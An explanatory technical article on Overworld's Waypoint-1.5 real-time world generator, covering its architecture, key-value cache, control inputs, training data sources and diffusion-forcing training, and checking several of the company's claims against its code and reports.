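# Waypoint-1.5: Overworld's real-time world generator for consumer PCs

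## What Overworld released and how an interactive world model works

On 9 April 2026 Overworld, a startup in Providence, Rhode Island, released Waypoint-1.5, a neural network that generates a first-person world as video while a player moves through it with keyboard and mouse. The network is small enough to run on a gaming PC. Rajpal, Matiana and colleagues point out in *Waypoint-1.5*, the company's mid-2026 technical report, that comparable systems mostly run in data centres and stream video to the player.

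The release has two versions, 720p and 360p, named after common video resolutions. The 720p version is for desktop graphics cards from Nvidia's RTX 30 series onwards, and the 360p version is for laptops and weaker machines. Anyone can download the weights of both (the learned numbers that make up the network) from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The model cards, Overworld's *Waypoint-1.5-1B* and *Waypoint-1.5-1B-360P*, list the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows modification and commercial use. For people who don't want to work with code, Overworld (2026) announced Biome, a desktop program with a simple installer, and Overworld.stream, a website that runs the model in the cloud. Both use WorldEngine, the company's inference library (the code that runs a trained network). Overworld's *Waypoint-1.5* (2026), the launch post on Hugging Face, reports that nearly a dozen programs by outside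 developers also use WorldEngine.

### Seed image, key press, next frame

A session starts from a seed image, such as a photograph of a forest path. The program gives this image to the network as the first moment of the world. When the player presses W, the usual key for walking forward, the network generates pictures of what the viewer might plausibly see after taking a step along the path. The program displays these pictures, adds them to the history, reads the keyboard and mouse again, and repeats the process.

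The sample code on the 720p model card is short. It loads an image and runs the network once with no key pressed and the mouse still, then runs a loop 150 times with the W key held down. Each pass generates four frames, for a total of 600, or ten seconds of walking forward at 60 frames a second. The code also passes in the text "An explorable world", although Rajpal and colleagues describe a network that works from past frames and controls and takes no free text.

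Such a system is called an interactive world model. It generates the next moment of a visible world from what came before and the user's controls. *WorldFoundry* (2026), a paper on common infrastructure for this kind of research, lists the same inputs: one or more starting images, the history so far, and the controls. It distinguishes these models from offline video synthesis because the player can react to what the model has just generated.

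An interactive model has to finish each moment in order, and fast enough that the player does not feel a delay, because the player's next key press does not exist yet. With an ordinary video generator such as OpenAI's Sora, the user types a prompt, waits, and then gets a video, as Andrew Lapp, who works on training and inference at Overworld, described in Machine Learning Street Talk's *60FPS Playable AI-worlds on Consumer GPUs* (2026). The wait may be long, and the generator can work on the beginning and end of the clip together because no new input arrives while it runs.

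### No engine and no stored 3D model

A conventional video game also reads the controls and draws the next frame in a loop, but it differs from an interactive world model in what the computer keeps in memory between frames. A game engine stores a description of the world, including the shape of every wall, the position of every object, and the rules for collisions. It draws each frame from that description, so a wall behind the player still exists because its data is still in memory.

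Waypoint-1.5 has no such description. "There is no game engine", Overworld's co-founder Shahbuland Matiana says in GamesBeat's *Overworld releases AI-based Waypoint 1.5 real-time world simulation system*. He was talking about a demonstration model that the company had tuned on one particular game, but the same is true of the released network, whose only inputs are earlier frames and the player's controls. The startups Decart and Etched had already used this approach to build Oasis, a Minecraft-like world that a network generates frame by frame from keystrokes and mouse movements. *No Game Engine Required* described it as a video game without a game engine.

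Matiana's favourite example is a door, which in an ordinary game opens only if a developer built the room behind it. A network that predicts pictures can generate a room on the spot, so in principle every door leads somewhere. But the room exists only as a sequence of recent pictures, and once the network can no longer access them, it may generate a different room behind the same door.

On the programmers' forum Hacker News, a user called roskelld described trying Overworld's previous model with a mock-up of a fantasy game that had a weapon in the foreground. After a few steps forward, the weapon had melted into the scenery, and turning the camera changed the whole style of the place. roskelld complained of "no spatial memory, no collision". In the same thread, *Waypoint-1*, another user, avaer, said the account matched their own day of tinkering with the model. These are two people's impressions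 of an older version, but they fit what one would expect from a world with no stored layout.

Waypoint-1.5's worlds look three-dimensional in the way a film does. Perspective shifts as the viewer moves, and near things pass in front of far ones. The worlds have no underlying mesh, map or set of coordinates that a player could export or a program could query, so the phrase "3D worlds" in the headline of The Decoder's *Overworld's Waypoint-1.5 brings AI-generated 3D worlds to Mac and Windows* could mislead. Ma (2026), in *Valerant*, notes that action-conditioned video generally supplies views, while most 3D games need explicit geometry for movement and interaction. *Valerant* adds a separate stage, which Waypoint-1.5 lacks, to reconstruct a lasting 3D map from the generated views with a mapping technique used in robotics.

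### Latent frames, noise and the reach of the past

Raw pictures are too bulky for a network to produce at this pace, so Waypoint-1.5 works on video compressed by an autoencoder, a pair of small networks. One network compresses video into a compact code, and the other turns the code back into pictures. Each unit of code, called a latent frame, represents four displayed frames, so 60 displayed frames a second require 15 latent frames. In the 720p version, each latent frame is a grid of 32 by 64 cells with 32 numbers in every cell. That is about 65,000 numbers, compared with 6.3 million colour values in the four pictures.

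Overworld gave up some immediacy of control in Waypoint-1.5 to get a larger picture at a higher frame rate. Three months before the release, Matiana had criticised rival video models in a Machine Learning Street Talk interview for compressing four frames into one. The player's input then reaches the model only once every four frames, which he said "can add pretty bad latency". Waypoint-1, the model he was presenting, compressed each frame separately for that reason, but Waypoint-1.5 adopts the four-to-one scheme. The problem is milder than in his example, a model running at six latent frames a second with a further half-second of delay. Waypoint-1.5 runs at fifteen latent frames a second, so the controls register every 67 milliseconds instead of every 167.

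The network that produces the latent frames is a diffusion transformer with 1.28 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers. A transformer is the type of network behind chatbots, and "diffusion" means that it makes a picture by removing noise. Each new latent frame starts as random static. The network estimates which way to move from the static towards a clean frame that fits the history and the controls, the program takes a step in that direction, and the network estimates again from the new position. Lapp said in the interview that one step is not enough because the first estimate is only roughly right, and later steps correct it. The released model takes four of these denoising steps per latent frame. Lapp compared the model to a cross between a chatbot's language model and an image generator. It adds the next frame to a video much as a language model adds the next word to a text.

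The network generates each frame using a limited stretch of past frames, called its context window. The previous model's window was two seconds long. Overworld's model card gives ten seconds for Waypoint-1.5 in a comparison table, but also lists a context of 512 frames, which is about eight and a half seconds at 60 frames a second. Anything older has no direct influence on what comes next. A tower that the player saw half a minute ago can affect the next frame only through traces it left in more recent ones.

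After the first moments, the network generates each frame mostly from earlier frames it generated itself. A continuous run of this kind is called a rollout. Small errors in one frame affect the next, so the scene gradually becomes less stable, which is called drift. Overworld warns on the model card that long rollouts "may drift, collapse, or become inconsistent".

Some moments of play are harder for the model than others. In its model card for *Waypoint-1.1-Small*, an interim model, Overworld distinguishes "continuations" from "generations". In a continuation, the network rearranges what the context frames already contain, such as a fire from the seed image that keeps flickering or a figure that stays in view as the camera moves. In a generation, the model must invent what is there because the player has turned all the way around or walked far enough. Overworld associates the failures listed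 on the card (faces, people and animals, lettering, realistic motion) with generations. A short demonstration that moves gently forward from an attractive image is therefore a fairly easy test.

### The company and its first model

Overworld was founded in 2025 as Wayfarer Labs. Its chief executive, Louis Castricato, left his doctorate at Brown University in his eighth year of studying language models. He felt fundamental research on them was over and only applications remained, according to Associated Press' *‘Godmother of AI’ and tech entrepreneurs draw investors by pivoting from chatbots* (2026). Matiana came to the project through games and lucid dreaming, in which sleepers know they are dreaming and can steer the dream. He has said he wants to make such experiences as easy to share as a video game. When Sora appeared in 2024, he saw convincing worlds that nobody could interact with,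 and he moved from language models to diffusion, which he learned at the image-generation company Stability AI.

Overworld is very small for an AI laboratory. In a January press release, Overworld (2026) reported a first funding round of $4.5 million, led by the venture firm Kindred Ventures. Individual investors included Logan Kilpatrick and senior people from Snowflake and Roblox. GamesBeat reported in April that the total was about $5 million and that the company was raising more. The technical report has fifteen authors.

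That January release, Waypoint-1, came out on 20 January 2026 as a research preview for researchers, engineers and builders. It had 2.3 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as its successor, and produced a 360p picture. A text prompt influenced every frame along with the controls, and Overworld planned to let players describe new events mid-session. The Waypoint-1.5 network no longer takes text. Visitors to the hosted service can still type a description, but Overworld's software converts it into a seed image and other starting material before the world model runs.

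Waypoint-1 also shows why the company's speed figures need careful reading. In the January interview, Lapp said it ran at 60 frames per second on an RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card, but Overworld's April table lists 20 for the same model and card. Lapp was most likely counting runs of the network rather than finished frames. He also mentioned 15,000 tokens a second (a token here is one patch of the compressed picture), with 256 tokens in each run. That works out to about 59 runs a second, and each frame needed at least four runs.

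### The "immersion gap"

Overworld makes its fullest case for interactive worlds in *Waypoint-1.5 Brings Real-Time AI Worlds to Everyday GPUs* (2026). It argues that recent progress in generated worlds has mostly been in how they look, while people who have tried one talk afterwards about what they did there and how the place reacted. In the company's view, a world feels real when it responds, develops and stays consistent as people explore it. Overworld calls the difference between watching a scene and feeling inside it the immersion gap. It says closing the gap takes low delay and good control, and that a model that needs a cluster of processors will remain a demonstration, which is why it made a small model that runs on the player's own machine. Castricato told the Associated Press, "We optimize for interaction above anything else."

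The first half of this argument is plausible to anyone who has played a laggy game, though Overworld offers no survey or experiment to support its claim about what people remember. The argument that responsiveness calls for local hardware is weaker, because a nearby data centre can also respond quickly, and Overworld runs its own cloud service. When Tim Scarfe interviewed Matiana and Lapp in January, he asked why Overworld didn't start with the cloud. Matiana emphasised privacy, ownership and the freedom to experiment more than delay. Those are decent reasons to run the model locally, but they are separate from responsiveness.

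Overworld's thesis calls for a world that responds quickly and stays coherent as the player explores it, but a small network with a few seconds of context is poorly suited to maintaining that coherence. The measurements in the technical report are mostly of speed, which doesn't establish whether the model shows the right thing when the player presses a key.

In the launch material Overworld made these claims for Waypoint-1.5:

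- It generates worlds at up to 720p and 60 frames per second on consumer hardware. The Hugging Face post narrows this to desktop cards from the RTX 3090 to the 5090.
- The 360p version runs smoothly on a wide range of mid-to-high-end gaming PCs.
- The release supports both Mac and Windows, according to the press release, although the company's two posts of the same day promise Apple's own chips only "eventually" and "soon".
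- Roughly 100 times more training data than the first Waypoint had makes the picture better and the environments and motion more coherent.

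## How the network turns past frames and key presses into the next frame

While the player on the forest path holds down W, WorldEngine runs the network several times to remove the noise from each new latent frame, passing in the state of the controls each time. It then runs the network once more to store a record of the finished frame, and decodes the frame into pictures. Rajpal and colleagues write the network's task as p(zₜ | z<ₜ, c<ₜ), the probability of the next latent frame z given the earlier latent frames and the controls c.

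Overworld's *Source code for world_engine.world_engine*, the central file of the inference library, implements the loop in a few dozen lines. Several Waypoint models share this library, and the published copy may be older than Waypoint-1.5. It is still a good guide to the released network because its layer sizes reproduce the model's exact parameter count, as shown below.

### From pictures to tokens

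The autoencoder in Waypoint-1.5 is TAEHV 1.5. It belongs to a family of tiny autoencoders, published in *TAEHV* (Boer Bohan, 2025), that imitate the large ones in existing video generators. TAEHV 1.5 imitates the one in Tencent's Hunyuan Video 1.5 and shrinks a picture sixteenfold in both height and width. The 720p version of Waypoint-1.5 works on pictures 512 pixels high and 1,024 wide (fewer pixels than standard 720p), so its grid has 32 by 64 cells. Each cell holds 32 numbers, called channels, that describe a 16-by-16-pixel square over four displayed frames.

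A project page copied in drawthingsai's *Tiny AutoEncoder for Hunyuan Video* compares the full Hunyuan autoencoder with the tiny one on a GH200, an Nvidia data-centre chip. The full version needed two to three seconds and 6 to 9 gigabytes of memory to decode 61 small frames, while the tiny one needed about half a second and less than half a gigabyte. These figures are for the general design, not specifically for version 1.5, but the gap is large enough to explain Overworld's choice. The tiny version's picture quality is slightly lower. This decoder produces every picture the player sees, so any detail it cannot reproduce is missing from the screen, however good the transformer's output is.

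Rajpal and colleagues also describe the latent frames as much more compact than those of the original autoencoder, which looks like a mistake. According to the project page, TAEHV encodes and decodes the same latents that the corresponding video generators use, so the compressed video is the same size. The saving comes from using smaller networks to do the compression.

A transformer works on a list of vectors called tokens. A learned projection makes one token from each two-by-two block of cells in the grid, turning the block's 128 numbers into a vector of 2,048. The 32-by-64 grid becomes 16 rows of 32 tokens, or 512 tokens per latent frame. Each token represents a patch of 32 by 32 pixels over a fifteenth of a second. The extra length of the vector leaves room for later layers to add information about the surroundings, the past and the controls.

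The 360p version works on pictures of 256 by 512 pixels, which give 128 tokens. Overworld describes it as the same model with extra training at the lower resolution, and it has the same number of parameters. Most of the work per frame is proportional to the number of tokens, so it falls to a quarter of what the higher-resolution version needs, while the work for attention, which compares tokens in pairs, falls to a sixteenth.

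### Attention within a frame and back in time

The 512 tokens pass through 24 transformer blocks in sequence. Each block first uses attention to pass information between tokens. It then runs a small two-layer network on each token separately, widening the token's vector from 2,048 numbers to 8,192 and narrowing it again. Some blocks mix in the player's controls between these two stages. Each stage adds its result to the token's vector rather than replacing it, so later blocks can still use what earlier ones computed.

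For attention, the network computes a query, a key and a value from each token, all of them short vectors. It compares a token's query with the keys of other tokens and gives the token a weighted average of their values, with the largest weights where query and key match best:

output of token i = Σⱼ softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ / √64) vⱼ

The softmax function turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to one, and 64 is the length of each query and key. If a fern stands at the right of the path, it should look larger and move towards the edge of the picture as the player walks forward. A token near the edge can get information about the fern from the patch where it appeared in an earlier frame, slightly nearer the centre.

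Each token in the new frame attends to every other token in that frame and to tokens from past frames, but not to future frames. Rajpal and colleagues call this frame-causal attention. They train the network with the same restriction, so it can generate video live without changes. A chatbot's language model applies the restriction to every token because it writes one token at a time. This network generates the 512 tokens of a frame together, which lets the left and right halves of a horizon match in height.

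The network makes these comparisons in 32 parallel sets, called heads. Each head has its own queries, but every two heads share one set of keys and values, so there are only 16 of those sets. This arrangement, called grouped query attention, saves memory, because the program has to keep the keys and values of past frames. For one latent frame in one layer of the 720p version, they come to 512 × 16 × 64 × 2, or about a million numbers, which take up roughly 2 megabytes at 16 bits each. Sixteen past frames and the current one, over 24 layers, take about 0.86 gigabytes. With 32 sets of keys and values, the total would be 1.7 gigabytes, a significant amount on a gaming card with 8 gigabytes of memory, and the card would also have to move twice as much data for each frame.

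The formula above doesn't depend on a token's position, so a transformer needs another way to distinguish the top-left patch from the bottom-right one, or the last frame from one a second ago. Waypoint-1.5 uses rotary position embedding, which treats the numbers in a query or key as pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. When the network compares a rotated query with a rotated key, position affects the score only through the difference between their angles, so the score reflects how far apart the two tokens are.

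Overworld's variant, OrthoRoPE, uses separate pairs for time, height and width. Each head has 64 numbers, or 32 pairs. Overworld's *Source code for world_engine.model.attn* assigns 16 pairs to time, eight to height and eight to width. Rajpal and colleagues give the same figures but call them "dimensions", although they add up to only half of the 64. For time, the fastest pairs turn by one radian per latent frame and the slowest by about 3,000 times less, so together they cover both short and long gaps. For height and width, the code keeps the fastest rotation below the limit at which adjacent patches would become ambiguous.

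Because positions are relative, the program can rotate a key once, when it processes the frame, and then store it. As the frame gets older, the difference in angle between its key and each new query remains correct, so the key doesn't need to be rotated again.

The attention layers also have a shortcut called a value residual. Each layer blends its own values with those the first layer computed for the same tokens. The blend starts at half and half, and the network learns the proportion from there. The first layer's values are the closest to the raw latent frame, so the shortcut plausibly helps later layers keep fine detail, though Rajpal and colleagues report no test of the network without it.

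### Adjusting every layer to the noise level

The network processes the same frame at several stages, from pure static to an almost finished picture. When the frame is pure static, the network has to place the path and the trees, and near the end it only has to sharpen bark and leaves. It therefore receives the noise level σ (sigma) as an input, which runs from 1 for pure static to 0 for a clean frame.

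A single number between 0 and 1 is a faint signal among thousands. Overworld's *Source code for world_engine.model.nn* first expands it into 512 sines and cosines of different frequencies, then passes these through a small network to get a vector of 2,048 numbers. From that vector a further layer produces a scale s, a bias b and a gate g for each of the block's two main stages. Rajpal and colleagues give the formula for applying them:

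AdaLN(x; s, b, g) = g ⊙ LN(x)·(1 + s) + b

Here x is a token's vector, LN (layer normalisation) rescales it to a standard size, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element. So the scale and bias amplify, dampen or shift individual features of the token according to how noisy the frame is.

The formula blurs the role of the gate. In Overworld's *Source code for world_engine.model.world_model*, the scale and bias act on what goes into a stage, and the gate multiplies what comes out:

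x ← x + g ⊙ F(LN(x)·(1 + s) + b)

F stands for either the attention or the per-token network. The gate controls how much a stage contributes at a given noise level, and when the gate is zero, the token passes through unchanged. According to the technical report, the layer that produces the gates starts training with all its weights at zero, so each block at first does almost nothing to its input.

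All 24 blocks share one copy of this layer, a design that Overworld took from the open video model Wan. Each block has only a small learned offset of its own. The shared layer has 25 million parameters. Giving each block a separate copy would add another 579 million and make the network almost half as large again. Sharing probably reduces flexibility somewhat, but every block needs the same information, the frame's noise level, and the offsets let each block respond to it differently.

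This mechanism adds almost no computation during play. The released model uses only five noise levels, four while it removes noise and a noise level of zero for the finished frame. Overworld's *Modeling Specifics*, part of the library's documentation, lists components that look up stored scale, bias and gate values instead of computing them for every frame.

### How keys, mouse and scroll wheel enter

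For each latent frame, the program gives the network one description of the controls, encoded as 259 numbers. Of these, 256 are on-or-off entries for the buttons (the W key is number 87), two give the horizontal and vertical mouse movement, and one gives the scroll wheel as −1, 0 or 1. A small network turns them into a control vector c of 2,048 numbers, as many as each token has.

A module called MLPFusion then combines this vector with every token in the frame:

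x ← x + SiLU(W₁x + W₂c)·W₃

W₁, W₂ and W₃ are learned matrices. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones close to zero. Because the network combines x and c inside this function, the same key press can change different patches in different ways. When the player walks forward, a fern at the edge of the path should move outwards quickly, while the distant sky should hardly change. If the network only added c to the tokens, it would shift all 512 in the same direction at that point, and later layers would have to make the patches change differently.

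One description of the player's input has to cover all four displayed frames. In the training data, the mouse numbers are the net movement since the previous reading. A flick to the right and back within 67 milliseconds adds up to zero, so the network cannot distinguish it from a mouse at rest.

Rajpal and colleagues write that the controls enter at each transformer block. The size of the network indicates otherwise. In Overworld's code the interval between blocks with a control module is a setting, and the module is marked as optional in the technical report's own diagram of a block. Adding up the layer sizes in the code, with the published settings, the output layer from the technical report's diagram and a control module in every third block, gives this breakdown:

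| Part of the network | Copies | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Per-token networks | 24 | 805 |
| Attention | 24 | 302 |
| Control fusion | 8 | 101 |
| Shared layer for scale, bias and gate | 1 | 25 |
| Noise-level encoder | 1 | 21 |
| Control encoder | 1 | 19 |
| Input and output layers, small offsets | – | 9 |

The unrounded total is 1,281,959,992, which exactly matches the figure in the technical report. With control modules in all 24 blocks, the network would have about 1.48 billion parameters, so the controls almost certainly enter in only eight. They still affect later blocks, since each block passes its tokens to the next.

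The model card's sample code includes the phrase "An explorable world", which is most likely a leftover from Waypoint-1. The library can feed a text description into a Waypoint model through extra attention layers, and it uses that phrase by default if the user supplies none. The same sum shows that Waypoint-1.5's parameter count leaves no room for these layers, and the library skips the text when a model lacks them.

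### One second in detail, eight and a half in samples

How far back a token can attend depends on the layer. Eighteen of the 24 layers have a local window of 16 latent frames, or about 1.1 seconds at 15 latent frames a second. The other six, one in every four, cover 128 latent frames, or about 8.5 seconds, but keep only every eighth frame, which leaves 16 frames about half a second apart.

Attending to all 128 frames would mean comparing each new token with more than 65,000 others. Either window reduces that number to around 8,700, including the tokens of the new frame. The long window takes no more computation than the short one, but it leaves gaps between the frames it samples. A lantern flare lasting a quarter of a second could easily fall between two samples.

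The long-range layers attend only to the samples, according to Overworld's *Source code for world_engine.model.kv_cache* and the technical report's section on inference, though one sentence in the report could suggest that they also attend to the recent frames. Only the local layers can reliably attend to the frame just before the new one. The code counts the new frame as part of the local window, so those layers have 15 past frames, or exactly one second.

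The 512 frames on Overworld's model card are displayed frames, four for each of the 128 latent frames in the long window. At 60 frames a second they last about 8.5 seconds, so the card's "10 seconds" appears to be rounded up. The increase from Waypoint-1's two seconds probably comes from packing four displayed frames into each latent frame while keeping the window at 128 latent frames. Without that packing, the window would last 2.1 seconds at 60 frames a second.

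Information about frames that have left the window can remain in the network's stored keys and values, as well as in recent pictures. The keys and values stored for a frame in the tenth layer, for example, come from tokens that have already passed through nine layers of attention to earlier frames, so they can hold traces of events that the pictures no longer show. Rajpal and colleagues don't measure how much information remains this way.

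### The key-value cache

The key-value cache keeps the keys and values that each layer has already computed for past frames, so each pass needs only 512 tokens. Without the cache, the program would have to run every frame in the window through the network again for each new frame. For the full 128 frames, that would mean 65,536 tokens per pass.

Each layer's cache is a ring buffer, a fixed row of slots that the program fills in order and then reuses from the beginning. In a local layer with 16 slots, the seventeenth frame overwrites the first. Memory use and the work per frame therefore stay the same whether the session has lasted ten seconds or an hour. In the long-range layers, the program gives a permanent slot only to frames whose number is a multiple of eight. If it instead took every eighth frame counting back from the present, the selection would change with each new frame, and the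 program would have to store all 128 frames to have the right ones ready.

The published code reserves more memory than this design needs. In each long-range layer, it reserves space for all 128 frames but uses only enough for 16. If the released version still does this, about 1.4 gigabytes of graphics memory are reserved but unused at 720p.

At the start of a session, the program encodes the seed image as frame zero and runs the network on it once, with the noise level at zero, solely to store its keys and values in the cache. The first generated frame has no other past frame to draw on. Because zero is a multiple of eight, the seed also takes a slot in the long-range layers. It stays there until frame 128 replaces it, about 8.5 seconds into the session. After that, the network draws only on frames it generated.

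While the network removes noise from a new frame, the program keeps the ring frozen. The unfinished frame's tokens attend to one another, so they need keys and values too. The program stores these in a separate space at the end of the buffer, and each denoising step overwrites them. The fourth step finishes the frame, but the keys and values from that step were computed from a version that still contained noise. The program therefore runs a fifth pass on the finished frame with the noise level set to zero, ignores the picture that this pass would produce, and copies the keys and values into the ring. Rajpal and colleagues count four passes per frame, which is right for denoising alone. The pass that fills the cache brings the total to five, or 75 passes for each second of video at full speed.

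The extra pass is worth running because each entry stays in use for so long. The local layers use every stored frame for the next second, and the long-range layers use some of them for more than eight seconds. Keys and values from an early denoising step would describe nearly pure noise, and every frame generated in that time would build on them. The distilled network also learned to work from clean frames, so noisy entries would be unlike its training data. Clean here means only free of noise, however. The system doesn't check finished frames for mistakes, so it also stores a frame in which a tree trunk has melted into the path.

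### Back to pictures

The TAEHV decoder turns the finished grid into four pictures. Rajpal and colleagues measured its speed at about 800 frames a second on an RTX 5090, using 16-bit numbers. If these are displayed frames, as the researchers' wording suggests, decoding takes about 1.25 milliseconds per picture, or 5 milliseconds per latent frame.

Overworld calls the decoding overhead negligible compared with generating the frame. That is fair for playback at 60 frames a second, which allows 67 milliseconds per latent frame. It is less convincing for Overworld's fastest result on the same card, which takes about 9 milliseconds to generate a latent frame at 720p. Decoding would add more than half to that time, unless the program generates and decodes in parallel.

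The decoder also suits live use because it is fully causal, according to Boer Bohan. It never needs a later frame to decode an earlier one, so a program can show each frame as soon as it is ready. The project provides a streaming mode, intended for world models among other things, that decodes video step by step as it arrives.

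## Pretraining on recorded gameplay

The network has to learn from examples that the W key produces a step along the forest path, because nothing in its design links the two. It learns this, and what paths and forests look like, by adjusting its 1.28 billion parameters. Overworld trained it in two stages. The first, pretraining, used recordings of people playing video games. The second trained the network on its own output and made it much faster.

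### What the recordings contain

Rajpal and colleagues pretrained Waypoint-1.5 on Owl-Control, a private dataset of more than 100,000 hours of gameplay from hundreds of games. The video is 720p at 60 frames a second, and a logger recorded the keyboard, mouse and scroll wheel up to 10,000 times a second.

Before training, Overworld grouped the control readings into 15 buckets a second, one for each latent frame. One bucket can cover 667 readings, which the program reduces to a single description of the controls, so the network never receives the individual readings. Rajpal and colleagues don't explain what happens when a player presses and releases a key within one bucket. If the bucket stores only the state of the controls at its end, the network receives no record of that key press.

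Fifteen readings a second is normal for this kind of data. *AceAction-5M* (2026), a dataset for training game-playing agents, uses 16 or 20. The fast logger is probably most useful for timing. If the log ran 67 milliseconds late, every key press would land one bucket too late, and the network would learn that the view turns before the mouse moves. *Lumine* (2025), a project on game-playing agents, tested the timing of its logs by replaying the inputs in the game and comparing the result with the original footage, a test Overworld does not report. The replay usually matched the footage for a few seconds but drifted from it over more than ten, partly because the games contain some randomness.

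At 15 latent frames a second, 100,000 hours come to 5.4 billion latent frames, or about 2.8 trillion tokens at the higher resolution. Rajpal and colleagues don't report how long the training took or what hardware it ran on.

### Why video alone is not enough

The internet has plenty of gameplay video, but most of it lacks the player's inputs, as *NitroGen* (2026) notes. A network trained only on such video can learn to keep trees sliding to the left once they have started, but it can't learn that moving the mouse to the right makes them slide, because the mouse movements aren't in the data. *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the shortage of video with recorded actions as a major bottleneck.

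Researchers can try to fill in the missing inputs with an inverse dynamics model, a network that predicts from a few frames which keys the player was pressing. Pillai, Prashnani and colleagues (2026) explain in *Pixels to Keys* that this is hard because inertia can keep the view moving after the player lets go of a key, different keys can produce the same picture, and some presses barely show, such as steering a car that is already pushing against a wall. They cite D2E, a billion-parameter model whose keyboard accuracy was 63% on Battlefield 6 and 28% on Ogu and the Secret Forest, two games it had not trained on.

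High overall accuracy can also hide failures on particular keys. When Pillai and colleagues applied their method to Cyberpunk 2077, a first-person game, it got 91% of key states right. But a key is often up, so a model can score well by guessing "not pressed". They therefore also calculated F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed presses and false alarms. F1 was only 0.57 and 0.54 for the keys that move the player left and right. They trained on about an hour of footage, and a larger effort would probably do better. Still, a world model trained on labels like these would learn from many sideways steps paired with the wrong key.

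There are other ways to get the inputs. Some players show their controller on screen, and *NitroGen* reads the button presses from these overlays in videos of more than 1,000 games. Hancke and Lau (2026), in *EgoCS-400K*, reconstructed 10,000 hours of Counter-Strike from public match files that record the players' actions. A third approach trains a network to infer its own set of controls from unlabelled video. According to *Olaf-World* (2026), such a model is controllable only if the inferred controls mean the same thing in different scenes, which is hard to achieve. Logged controls avoid this problem but tie the model to one type of input device. This is a small limitation for Overworld, since its users play with a keyboard and mouse.

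Owl-Control is large for a dataset with logged controls. It has ten times as many hours as *EgoCS-400K*, which covers a single game series, and nearly twenty times as many as *AceAction-5M*, which has about 5,180 hours.

Even a perfect input log doesn't show what each key does, because that can vary between games. W means "forward" in most first-person games, but E might open a door in one and drink a potion in another. The network isn't given the name of the game, so the key's effect has to be inferred from the picture. Players also tend to hold W for seconds at a time. The previous frames then already show the player walking, so the log adds new information mainly when the player changes course. A network could therefore learn to rely on the frames and give the keys too little weight.

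Rajpal and colleagues randomly remove the controls from some training examples, so the network learns to predict the next frame both with and without them. The difference between the two predictions shows the effect of the controls, and classifier-free guidance later amplifies that difference to strengthen the network's response to the player.

The model learns anything that happens in the footage but isn't in the log as part of the world's own behaviour. Overworld staff helped to show this in an earlier paper, *COMBAT*, in which Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on about seven hours of the fighting game Tekken 3. They gave it the first player's buttons but not the second player's. The generated opponent still blocked, countered and strung attacks together, because the model had learned from the pictures how an opponent reacts. Waypoint-1.5 presumably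 learned how its animals, passers-by and weather behave in the same way, though from far more varied footage with less of each situation.

### Who recorded the footage

Rajpal and colleagues say the control log came from a "high-fidelity hardware logging layer", but don't identify the players or the recording program. The only account of payment is in *Overworld Releases Open-Source Real-Time Game World Generator*, a short news summary about Waypoint-1, which says Overworld paid users $5 an hour for recordings made in various games with the company's "special software". The summary doesn't name the software or give a source for the figure.

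Overworld could have afforded 100,000 hours of footage at $5 an hour. It would have cost $500,000, about a tenth of the roughly $5 million the company had raised by April. That doesn't confirm the rate or show that Overworld obtained all the footage this way.

Less is known about the rights of the companies that made the games. A player can agree to share a recording, but the characters, scenery and music in it usually belong to the publisher. Rajpal and colleagues don't list the games or mention any licence or permission from a publisher. They say they excluded sources known for personal information, adult content or material that "violates terms of service", without specifying whose terms. Many games have terms of their own, so this could mean that Overworld checked them, or only that it followed the rules of whatever site or service supplied the footage. (The company also scanned the footage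 itself for unsafe images.)

Outsiders can't settle the question by inspecting the data because Overworld has kept Owl-Control private. The Hugging Face page of Wayfarer Labs, the company's original name, listed no public datasets in June 2026. The only hint about a specific game concerns the older model, Waypoint-1. In the Hacker News thread that avaer started, the user roskelld reported that it had drawn an interface much like Cyberpunk 2077's, including a pop-up window, and guessed that the game featured heavily in the training data. The guess is reasonable, but one resemblance is weak evidence, and it doesn't show what Waypoint-1.5 was trained on.

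### Ten times the data, or a hundred

Overworld's published training data totals are 10,000 hours for Waypoint-1 and more than 100,000 hours for Waypoint-1.5, or about ten times as much. However, Overworld announced a hundredfold increase in its press release, and put it at "nearly" 100 times in the model card and launch post.

The larger factor would be right only if Waypoint-1 had been trained on about 1,000 hours of gameplay, or Waypoint-1.5 on about a million. "More than 100,000" could mean a somewhat higher total, but hardly a million.

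Measuring the data in other units doesn't close the gap. A 720p frame has four times as many pixels as a 360p frame, so ten times the hours gives 40 times the pixels. Counting tokens widens the gap. Waypoint-1 used 256 tokens for each displayed frame, or 15,360 per second of video at 60 frames per second, while Waypoint-1.5 uses 7,680 per second. Ten times the hours therefore gives only five times the tokens. The published hours support a tenfold increase, and Overworld has not explained the gap.

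More varied footage could well make the worlds more coherent, as Overworld says, but the company also changed the network, the autoencoder and the context window between the two releases. It has not reported training the same network on both amounts of data, which it would have to do to isolate the effect of the data.

### A separate noise level for every frame

During play, the network has to remove noise from a new frame using a history of finished ones. The obvious way to train it, called teacher forcing, is to have it predict the next frame of real footage from clean past frames. *Diffusion Forcing* (Chen, Marti Monso and colleagues, 2024) reports that networks trained this way become unstable when generating long videos, because errors build up until the history looks unlike anything in the training footage.

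Offline video generators usually avoid this by denoising a whole clip at once, with the same amount of noise on every frame. But a network trained that way isn't trained to complete one frame before the next one exists.

Overworld instead used Diffusion Forcing, a method proposed by Chen and colleagues that gives every frame in a clip its own random noise level. Chen and colleagues compare noise to a partial mask. A frame with no noise is fully visible, and adding noise hides more of it until pure noise hides it completely. The network learns to fill in the hidden parts, whichever frames they are in.

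One round of training goes as follows. For each latent frame i in a clip, the program draws a number εᵢ from the standard bell curve and converts it into a noise level between 0 and 1:

σᵢ = sigmoid(εᵢ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−εᵢ))

About two-thirds of the levels fall between 0.27 and 0.73, so almost clean frames and almost pure noise are both uncommon.

The program then draws the noise itself, one random value for each of the 65,536 numbers in a 720p latent frame. Rajpal and colleagues use ε for this noise too. With x for the clean frame, the noised frame is

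x_σ = x + σ(ε − x)

At σ = 0.5, for example, this is an equal mixture of the clean frame and the noise.

The network receives all the noised frames together with their noise levels and the controls. For each frame it estimates the velocity, the direction from the clean frame to the noise:

v* = ε − x

Since x_σ equals x + σv*, anyone who knew the exact velocity could recover the clean frame in one go by subtracting σv* from the noised frame. The program compares the network's estimate v̂ with the true velocity using the squared error,

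L = E[‖v* − v̂‖²]

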